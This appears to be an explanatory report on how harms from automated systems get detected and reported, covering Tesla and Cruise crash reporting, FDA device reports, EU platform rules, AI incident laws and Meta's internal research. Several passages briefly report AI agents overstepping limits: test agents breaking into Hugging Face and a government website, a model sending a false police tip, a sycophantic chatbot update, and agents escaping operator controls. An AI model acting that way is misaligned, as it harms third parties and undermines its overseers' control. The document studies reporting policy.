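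Harms can also become so common that news outlets stop reporting them. A local paper may cover the first sexual deepfake of a schoolgirl in a town but probably won't cover the fiftieth, so the number of recorded incidents could level off while the harm keeps growing. For harms that are very common, or too diffuse or private for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A survey could ask a random sample of teenagers how well they sleep and how much they use a chatbot, even if none of them had connected the two.

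## What regulators learn from mandatory reports and inspections

Unlike the people who run incident databases, regulators can often demand a company's files, and some also require companies to report certain harms without waiting for a request. But companies can only report harms they know about, and US investigators found that Tesla did not learn of every serious crash involving its software.

### Crashes missing from Tesla's data

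The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers of automated driving software to report crashes since 2021. Its order covers driverless cars and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. Older reporting rules were of little use for such software. According to NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, manufacturers filed quarterly, did not identify which cars had the software, and had to report a death only if somebody had already alleged a defect.

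In April 2024 NHTSA closed a long investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 211 of them, the Tesla ran into a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died. For 109 of these crashes, investigators had enough data to work out when an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact.

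Tesla's cars monitored whether drivers were engaged, and the drivers in these crashes had met the system's requirements. But in the 135 incidents where investigators could tell how the driver responded, 82% of drivers braked only in the last second or not at all. Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen these controls. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

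The investigation also showed how Tesla could miss a crash. Its cars send crash data over the mobile network, so the company may receive nothing if there is no signal or the impact breaks the antenna. It also receives data mostly for crashes that set off a pyrotechnic device, such as an airbag or a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes nationwide in 2021. Its investigators found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's data link had not picked up.

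The 18% figure covers cars of every make, so it isn't the share of Autopilot crashes that Tesla knew about. Tesla also hears about some crashes from customers and lawsuits, and a seat-belt tensioner can fire when no airbag does. The figure matters most when comparing crash rates. If cars on Autopilot crashed as often and as severely as other cars, counting only airbag crashes for Autopilot but all police-reported crashes for other cars would make Autopilot look about 5.6 times as safe (1 / 0.18). Tesla typically bases its published crash rates on pyrotechnic deployments, so a fair comparison needs the same measure for other cars.

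Most of Tesla's competitors know even less about their crashes because they wait for customers to file a claim. Tesla would therefore report more crashes even if its system were equally safe. For this reason, NHTSA didn't rely on comparing counts alone, and also studied how each crash happened. The evidence was still often thin, and investigators classed 131 of the 956 crashes as indeterminate.

### Reports that arrived months late

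Tesla's reporting problems continued after the recall. In August 2025, Claims Journal (2025) reported that NHTSA was looking into crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. The order generally required companies to report a crash within one or five days of learning of it. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

By October NHTSA had listed more than 100 possibly late reports. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), it asked Tesla for a history of outages that might have affected reporting. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching older data for crashes its systems had failed to flag, and why it had not reported a crash that, according to a newspaper, had killed four people. Refusing to answer could have cost Tesla up to $139 million.

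NHTSA is also investigating how Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that drivers must still supervise, performs in glare, airborne dust and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes in these conditions. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported as a result.

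One of the nine crashes killed someone on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and the next day began work on an update to the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The dates suggest that an earlier report might have led to an earlier repair, though they don't show when Tesla first knew about the crash. In July 2026, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for more information.

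NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* starts the reporting deadline when a company learns of a crash, not when the crash happens. Companies must pass on new information they receive but need not look for it. A manufacturer with poor data can therefore report few crashes without breaking any rule. NHTSA warns that the reports may not be representative of all crashes. It doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate.

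The public gets less information than NHTSA does. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. Those are the details an outsider most needs to judge whether the software was at fault. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) also question how much the public can learn from such redacted records.

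NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and makers of driver assistance no longer have to report a crash just because a car needed towing. The agency expects these and other changes to cut companies' reporting time from 31,319 to 19,208 hours a year. It found that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often came several days later. It also plans to make the order permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*.

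More reports would help NHTSA only if it had enough staff to read them. Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026) reports that the agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

### What Cruise left out

The main question about Tesla's late reports is what the company knew. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi business, had a different problem. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise knew about the crash but left the dragging out of its report.

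The next day, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that included the moments after the impact. It then filed its one-day and ten-day reports, neither of which mentioned the dragging. Cruise described the dragging in an update the following month, according to Products Liability Law Reporter, and maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith.

Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California later announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would also pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. Under the agreement, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report.

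SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise* (2024) reports that NHTSA learned by watching the video that the car had moved again, which the two written reports had omitted. Investigators often have little more than written reports. For the 510 Tesla crashes from the last year of the Autopilot review, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and data logs for only some.

### Medical devices

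The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected reports on medical devices for decades. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to hurt someone if it happened again, so the rules cover some near misses. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA publishes most of these reports in a database called MAUDE.

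These rules work best when a device fails visibly. If an infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, a nurse will probably notice and blame the pump. If software misses a small tumour on a scan, the radiologist may miss it too, and the patient finds out a year later. By then the hospital is likely to see the case as a late diagnosis, and perhaps nobody will suspect the software.

*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines 266 reports about devices that use machine learning, filed between 2015 and October 2021. About 16% described actual harm, and another 66% described hazards that could have caused it. Problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved a mistake in how people used a device, but those events were about four times as likely to involve harm. The reports help show how such devices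 fail, but they reveal little about errors that look like normal output, because somebody has to notice an error before reporting it.

The reports also often lack the facts needed to judge the software's role. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about devices that contain AI. They judged that the AI might have played a part in 108 of them and found too little information to tell in another 148 (34.5%). The share of reports in which the AI may have been involved could therefore be between 25% and 60%, depending on how many of the unclear cases are included.

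In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined adverse-event reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system is inadequate for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. One reason is that the system collects reports of single events, while a model's characteristic failures often show up only across many patients. In its reporting form, the FDA doesn't ask hospitals to compare error rates between groups.

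Some harmful software is also outside the system altogether. Epic, for example, sold its sepsis model without FDA authorisation as a medical device.

### What large platforms must assess and disclose

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks every year, whether or not an incident has occurred. The assessments must cover the platforms' design and algorithms, and harms such as those to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must also do an assessment before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, receives the full assessment, but platforms may remove confidential information from the public version.

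This duty can cover slow harms that would never become incidents, such as worse sleep among teenagers. But the platform writes its own assessment and may rely on the wrong evidence. In July 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Temu, an online marketplace, had underestimated the risk of illegal products. Temu had relied on general industry information instead of details about its own marketplace. The Commission had arranged test purchases and concluded from them that shoppers were very likely to come across products such as unsafe baby toys.

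The Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok, in February 2026, bear more directly on recommender systems. The Commission considered that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations could harm users. It also considered that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok rejected the findings. If the Commission is right, TikTok had relevant data but did not use it in its assessment. The data would still not establish how much harm the features had done, since time spent at night is only a sign of harm.

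In January 2026 the Commission also began to investigate whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding xAI's chatbot Grok to its platform, after users had created sexualised images of real people with it. Outsiders could not learn what X had assessed before the launch by testing the product.

Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act for access to a platform's internal data, if they are independent of commercial interests and are studying risks covered by the Act. The detailed rules list examples of what they may request, including records of what individual users saw and the results of A/B tests. Access to those results would let researchers examine experiments a company had chosen not to publish. However, researchers have to know what to ask for, and a platform may object that releasing the data would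 endanger security or trade secrets.

A separate part of Article 40 covers publicly visible data, such as posts, but even this has been hard for researchers to get. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, which X's terms of service prohibited them from collecting automatically. The rest of the fine was for misleading verification badges and an inadequate archive of advertisements. In October 2025 the Commission had also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok because their procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data.

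The first fine punished X for misleading users and hiding information. The Commission did not have to prove that X's feed had hurt anyone, which is harder than proving that data is missing. Such fines may still help reveal harm later if they make the data available.

### Reporting duties for general AI

Reporting rules for AI models in general are newer and differ in what triggers a report. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares several of them. The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) and for providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools (Article 73).

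| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | In effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread harm or disrupted critical infrastructure | The authority in the country where it happened | In practice, once the postponed high-risk rules apply |
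| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | The Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | January 2027 |

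The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. A hiring tool that illegally rejects women could therefore count. The California definition is much narrower. It covers theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if someone is killed or injured. It also covers catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape control is covered only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

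Article 72 of the AI Act could matter more for ordinary harms than any of the reporting deadlines. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life. A provider that does this properly will learn about problems that no user would report. However, in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. They now apply from December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect until those dates.

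None of the three state laws would likely require a report about a chatbot that flatters unstable users, as the GPT-4o update did. The United States has no comparable federal reporting duty. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that would create federal oversight and reporting for the most advanced models. After several incidents that autumn, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put an official in charge of designing a disclosure process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

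A shorter reporting deadline helps only when the delay comes after discovery. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour rule would have shortened that delay of more than two months by days at most. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to inform the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had breached a government website for health statistics. A deadline could have shortened that delay substantially if the law had covered the incident.

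### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, published a report, let outsiders investigate and notified the EU's AI Office. Most of what the public learned about the incident came from voluntary disclosure.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The breach had not killed or injured anyone, or caused damage on the scale the law requires. The threshold is the same whether luck or safeguards prevented serious damage. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have made a report mandatory.

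The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Yet Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI may not have been obliged to report the breach, because it arguably caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it isn't binding, so a company could reasonably have argued that it had no legal duty to report.

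OpenAI later disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from October 2025. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* that the company plans to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases involving other organisations will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details, so the events that affect outsiders most may be the slowest to become public. Any employee can flag a case, but the company decides which cases to disclose.

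### Near misses, investigators and safe harbours

GovAI recommends that lawmakers extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so rules limited to products on sale would not have covered it. GovAI also wants developers to preserve specified data and to make it easier to trace an agent's actions to the company running it. Without such records, an investigator might know that an AI agent had attacked a website but not which company was running it.

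US agencies have taken up part of this idea. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 three of them published voluntary guidance for incidents in which an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that break its operator's controls. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for sharing information about them. But it is about agents escaping control during training and evaluation, so it would not cover a product that slowly harms its users while working as its developer intended.

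GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Outside investigations so far have been voluntary and limited, and have left important questions open. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, earlier proposed a permanent agency to investigate incidents, alongside mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. Independence matters most when the company's account is incomplete. For example, Cruise's first reports would have misled any investigator who couldn't obtain the video.

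Candid reporting carries a legal risk because a good report explains what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards were missing, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. A company that expects a lawsuit may therefore write as little as the law allows. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and honestly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* supports similar protection, along with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

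A safe harbour could leave victims worse off, depending on what it protects, because a lawsuit is often their only way to obtain a company's records. In US aviation, people suing over a crash can't use the accident board's report on its probable cause as evidence, but they can still sue and get the underlying facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI would protect a company's analysis of its mistake without hiding the logs. But complete immunity for anything a company reports could reward it for reporting a harm it should have prevented.

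Aviation also shows that it matters who receives the reports. Pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator will usually waive a penalty if they do so promptly. The arrangement doesn't cover crimes or accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviews nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries and considers whether reports should go to regulators or other agencies, as well as the use of voluntary channels. Voluntary reporting may reveal more mistakes, but like the public databases, it can't show how common they are.

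### What wider reporting would cost

Every extra report takes time to write and to read. NHTSA dropped duplicate reports from several companies on the same crash because they added little and sometimes caused confusion. A regulator that receives thousands of reports of trivial near misses might also overlook a serious one. To limit the number of reports, the guidance for AI agents counts only events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, but companies will disagree about which events those are.

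For chatbots, reporting every incident would quickly become unmanageable. Mengesha and colleagues roughly estimated that chatbots gave harmful responses in about 4 million American conversations about suicide in 2025. If companies had to report each one, and each report took an hour, reporting would take about 4 million hours, more than 200 times NHTSA's estimate for all its crash reports. The reports would also put very private conversations into government files.

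Reporting each incident separately works for events that are rare and serious enough to investigate individually, such as a fatal crash or a break-in by an AI agent. For common harms, a regulator would learn more from a regular estimate of how often they occur, provided the company also disclosed how it defined the harm and its detector's error rates. Inspectors could then check a random sample of the underlying records, much as NHTSA watched Cruise's video instead of relying on the written report.

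## What insiders say and what internal documents show

A regulator who samples a company's records can only find what the company measured. Employees usually know what it chose to leave out and why. Some have explained these choices at workshops and in interviews. Lawsuits and leaks have also made a few companies' internal research public.

### Why practitioners say they miss harms

At the three workshops NIST held in 2025, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies described obstacles to monitoring. According to Rao and colleagues, many weren't sure what to measure. One said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others said human reviewers are expensive, and one participant saw no reason to build monitoring features that customers won't pay for. Organisations with too few AI experts may monitor the wrong things and become overconfident. Researchers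 can wait months for permission to run a field study.

Participants also described a habit of moving fast and breaking things, even where mistakes have serious consequences. They saw few rules or rewards that would make companies worry about the people their systems affect, and little incentive to report incidents. Some companies have good reason to withhold facts that would be useful to everyone else.

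Missing information about users was another problem. The same chatbot answer may be harmless to a doctor and dangerous to a child, but a company has to collect more personal data to know which of them is asking. Surveying users can overstate harm, because unhappy people are more likely to answer. Suppose that 1% of users have been harmed, and that 20% of those harmed answer a pop-up survey, compared with 2% of everyone else. About 9% of the responses would then come from harmed users, nine times their true share.

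The workshops are more useful for identifying obstacles than for ranking them. NIST worked from notes rather than recordings, and 84 of the 157 participants at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, though participants could choose more than one role.

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners on product teams and surveyed another 267. Teams often did not learn that a product treated some group badly until customers complained or the press reported it. Many could not check for themselves because they had no data on users' race or sex.

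Michael Madaio and colleagues spoke to 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies for *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022). The teams were planning to compare how well their systems worked for different groups of people, but they had trouble choosing the groups and the measures, and seldom consulted the people concerned. Business priorities led them to favour paying customers over marginalised groups, so harms to marginalised groups are the most likely to go unmeasured. Both studies predate most of today's chatbots, but the NIST participants described much the same obstacles.

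### Meta's research on its 2018 ranking change

The best-documented internal research comes from Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents, and The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Lawsuits have since made many more internal documents public.

In January 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to promote "meaningful social interactions" by giving more weight to comments, reshares and reactions. Staff later studied which posts benefited and how publishers and political parties had responded. Parties in several European countries told the company that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50% to 80% of its output. Facebook's data scientists warned of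 "unhealthy side effects" on political and news content.

They proposed removing a boost for posts that the software expected to be reshared in long chains. Facebook did so for political and health content in 2020. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, was unwilling to extend the change if it would materially reduce interactions between users. The company told the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the ranking change, and that people will find ways to exploit any ranking system.

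This research is fairly good evidence about what people posted and what spread. The parties had an incentive to blame the algorithm for their own tone, but the data scientists' analysis of posts supported their account. The research is weak evidence that the change made users more hostile, because it did not measure whether they became so. The 2020 election experiments did measure users' hostility and found no significant effect, but they began more than two years after the change.

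### The studies of teenagers

The documents that caused the most anger were about Instagram. In surveys and interviews from 2019 and 2020, the company's researchers asked teenagers which problems they had experienced and whether Instagram made those problems better or worse. Of the girls who had felt bad about their bodies, 32% said Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers with suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

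Facebook objected that journalists had picked out the worst results. It said that for all 12 problems except body image, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. It also said that about 1% of all the teenagers surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram. Both points describe the data fairly, but they aren't very reassuring. At that rate, a product used by 10 million teenagers would produce 100,000 such cases, and helping some girls doesn't cancel out the harm to others.

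Facebook's strongest objection was that surveys like these can't establish cause. A girl who feels worse after using Instagram doesn't know how she would have felt without it. She may blame the app for something school caused, or miss a real effect that built up slowly. The company could have learned more from a long randomised comparison, and it did run some experiments. One hid like counts because teenagers had said likes made them anxious. The Journal reported that hiding them didn't improve overall well-being, but Instagram still introduced it as an option in 2021.

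In September 2021, Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram. Meta has since added separate accounts for teenagers, with stronger privacy settings and limits on content. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that child safety experts and some former employees have called such features little more than window dressing.

### Two measures of bullying

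Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned to Instagram as a consultant, thought the company was measuring the wrong thing. Meta published the share of views that went to posts breaking its rules, which for bullying and harassment on Instagram was 0.05% to 0.06% in the third quarter of 2021. But in an internal survey of about 238,000 users that year, roughly 28% said they had witnessed bullying on Instagram in the past week and 8% said they had been its target.

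The states that later sued Meta presented this gap as evidence that the published figure was misleading. Both numbers could be right, however. If 0.055% of views are of bullying, and those views are spread randomly, someone who sees 600 posts in a week has a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.00055)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 28%

of seeing at least one. The agreement is partly luck, because users and moderators don't define bullying in the same way, and the survey could include private messages. The calculation still shows how a company can report a tiny rate while more than a quarter of its users see the harm every week. The published rate also can't show whether the target of a post was one of the people who saw it.

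### The deactivation study

In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents cited in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). According to the court filing, in a case brought by US school districts, Meta then stopped the work and internally blamed the negative findings on the "existing media narrative" about the company.

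Some staff disagreed. One wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* reports that another compared keeping the results quiet to the conduct of the tobacco industry. Reuters' *Meta buried ‘causal’ evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* reports that the filing also alleges Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The quoted results don't separate teenage girls from other users, so Meta could defend that answer as literally true, but it would still have left out results Congress would have wanted to know about.

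Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects", Fast Company reports. People who believe that Facebook is bad for them may feel better after quitting because they expect to. Random assignment doesn't remove this real weakness, since people know whether they have quit. The weakness was a reason for more research, which Meta had the means to do. To settle the question, it could have changed the feeds of randomly chosen users without telling them, then asked all users the same questions about mood.

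The study of deactivation before the 2020 election also measured mood. Six weeks off Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with one week off. This result points in the same direction as Project Mercury's, but the effect is small, and these participants also knew they had left Facebook.

### How leaks and lawsuits select evidence

Haugen chose which documents to copy, and journalists chose which of those to write about. People who leak files are usually worried about something, so they look for evidence of it. Lawsuits can uncover more because a court can make a company hand over material it would prefer to withhold. But the plaintiffs' lawyers decide what to quote, and they have no reason to include a reply that makes an alarming email look less serious.

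The choice of studies matters as much as the choice of quotations. Suppose a company runs 200 comparisons to test a product that has no effect, at the usual 5% significance level. About ten will show a statistically significant effect by chance, and about five of those effects will look harmful. Someone who released only those five results could make the product look dangerous, and the company could make it look beneficial by publishing only the other five. Outsiders would need a list of every study the company started, including the ones it stopped, to judge either selection.

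Internal documents are much better evidence of what a company knew. A slide from 2019 shows that somebody at Facebook had seen the body image results by then, even if the results were wrong. It doesn't show that senior managers had seen or believed them. For that, investigators need something like the email Béjar sent to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021, describing what users had reported in the survey.

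Testimony can explain why a company made a decision, which internal slides seldom do. Béjar told the jury in the states' case that Meta put profit before safety and designed its products around how often and how long people used them. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended the company's record. Former employees who testify may be unusually unhappy with the company, and current executives have an interest in defending it. Cross-examination can help expose these biases, but neither man can say from memory how many teenagers Instagram harmed.

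Leaks can also make a company look worse than more harmful competitors that did less research. Meta employed many social scientists, who produced many internal slides. A competitor that never asked teenagers how they felt would have no comparable documents to leak.

### The trials of 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a child safety case and set damages at $375 million, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. The privacy group EPIC reports that a related case in the state ended in August with a judgment of nearly $1 billion.

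The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report. The jury had deliberated for more than 40 hours over the case of a young woman who used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child. She also argued that the companies should have warned users of the risks. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). It was the first time a jury had held social media apps responsible in this way, but the verdict concerned only one person's case.

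The largest case began on 18 August in a federal court in Oakland, California, and ended eight days later in a settlement. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17.1 billion. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Scientific American reports that about $5.3 billion of the combined total depends on YouTube and TikTok accepting similar limits and matching the payment. New Mexico and Florida are not part of the deal.

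Brian Schwalb, the District of Columbia's attorney general, said that Meta's internal research had "confirmed" its platforms were addictive and harmful, News From The States reports. The surveys can't support a claim that strong. No jury ruled on whether the platforms were addictive or harmful, because the trial stopped in its second week. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, treats the settlement as a compromise. Meta (2026) presented it as a continuation of its efforts to support teenagers.

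Several terms of Meta's settlement could make future harm easier to detect. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes an independent auditor who has broad access to information and can report concerns directly to the attorneys general. Meta must also give teenagers a better way to report harmful content and respond to 90% of their reports within six hours. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the auditor will serve for five years, and Meta will share data with a new research foundation if users consent. Teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse, perhaps because the heaviest users are less willing to have their use examined.

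The settlement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it. Under its terms, minors will no longer see like counts on posts, although hiding them did not improve well-being in Instagram's own test. Other measures, such as a default two-hour daily limit and a block at night, are much larger changes than the one Instagram tested.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

The states relied heavily on Meta's own research, according to EPIC. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that such research is dangerous to have. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this incentive in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), which examines when the threat of being sued makes a firm investigate its own products.

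Suppose research into a product costs 1. There is a 10% chance that the product has a flaw, which would cause a loss of 100 unless the firm takes care, at a cost of 20. If the firm does the research and takes care only when it finds the flaw, the average cost is

1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.

If it does no research, it has to decide whether to take care without knowing whether the flaw exists. Taking care every time costs 20, while the average loss from not taking care is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so it takes no care. The research makes society better off by 7.

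Whether the firm does the research depends on how courts judge its conduct. If they consider only what the firm knew, they will find that an ignorant firm acted reasonably in not spending 20 to avoid an average loss of 10. The firm then pays nothing, and the victims bear the loss. A firm that did the research would have to pay for care whenever it found the flaw, or be liable for ignoring it.

| Who bears the cost | Research, then care if needed | No research |
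| --- | --- | --- |
| Society as a whole | 3 | 10 |
| The firm, if courts judge only what it knew | 3 | 0 |
| The firm, if courts judge what it should have found out | 3 | 10 |
| The firm, under strict liability | 3 | 10 |

Strict liability makes a firm pay for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. A firm that skips the research then pays 10 on average, so it does the research. Courts can get the same result by asking what the firm should have found out. Since research costing 1 would save an average of 0.1 × (100 − 20) = 8, they would find a firm negligent for not doing it. How far the law already does this depends on its doctrines of foreseeability.

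Both rules work only if victims can bring a successful claim. If a firm pays for 20% of the harm it causes, not knowing about the harm costs it 2 on average and research costs 3, so it won't do the research. In this example, research saves the firm money only if it pays for more than 30% of the harm. A firm may realistically pay that much after a crash with a police report. But if millions of teenagers sleep slightly worse, hardly any of them could prove a claim, so liability alone probably won't persuade a company to study the problem.

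The example also assumes that research gives a clear answer. Real findings are often ambiguous, like those of Project Mercury, and a jury may later treat an ambiguous finding as proof that the company knew. If research has a 5% chance of producing such a finding, and the finding would cost the firm 150 in court, the expected cost of research rises by 7.5, to 10.5. Ignorance is then cheaper even under strict liability. Heavy punishment for companies that know about a harm and do nothing gives them a reason to act on what they know, but it can also discourage them from investigating.

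Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that after the 2021 leaks, company lawyers had screened, altered or blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta said the claims were nonsense and based on selected documents. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022, including some on young people's safety. That number shows that research continued, but not whether lawyers had kept researchers away from the most sensitive questions.

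Companies have other reasons to look for harm. People may eventually stop using a product that makes them miserable, and researchers often join a company because they want to fix such problems. Shavell's model leaves out these motives, so it is better at showing which legal rules discourage research than at predicting how much research a particular company will do.

### Protection for staff who raise concerns

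When a company finds a harm and does nothing, an employee may be the only person who can tell anyone else, and doing so can be risky. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements never to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it was removing some of the harsher terms. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the company also created an anonymous hotline for staff. In June, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter calling for stronger protection.

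The letter's signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not protect them well. Those laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. The same gap affects reports of everyday harms. An employee who thinks a chatbot is too flattering, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the GPT-4o update, may have no violation to report.

Newer laws protect some insiders who report problems. California's SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to their managers or to certain authorities. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give regular updates to people who use it. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but this will be of little use to people who work on high-risk systems until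 the postponed rules for those systems apply.

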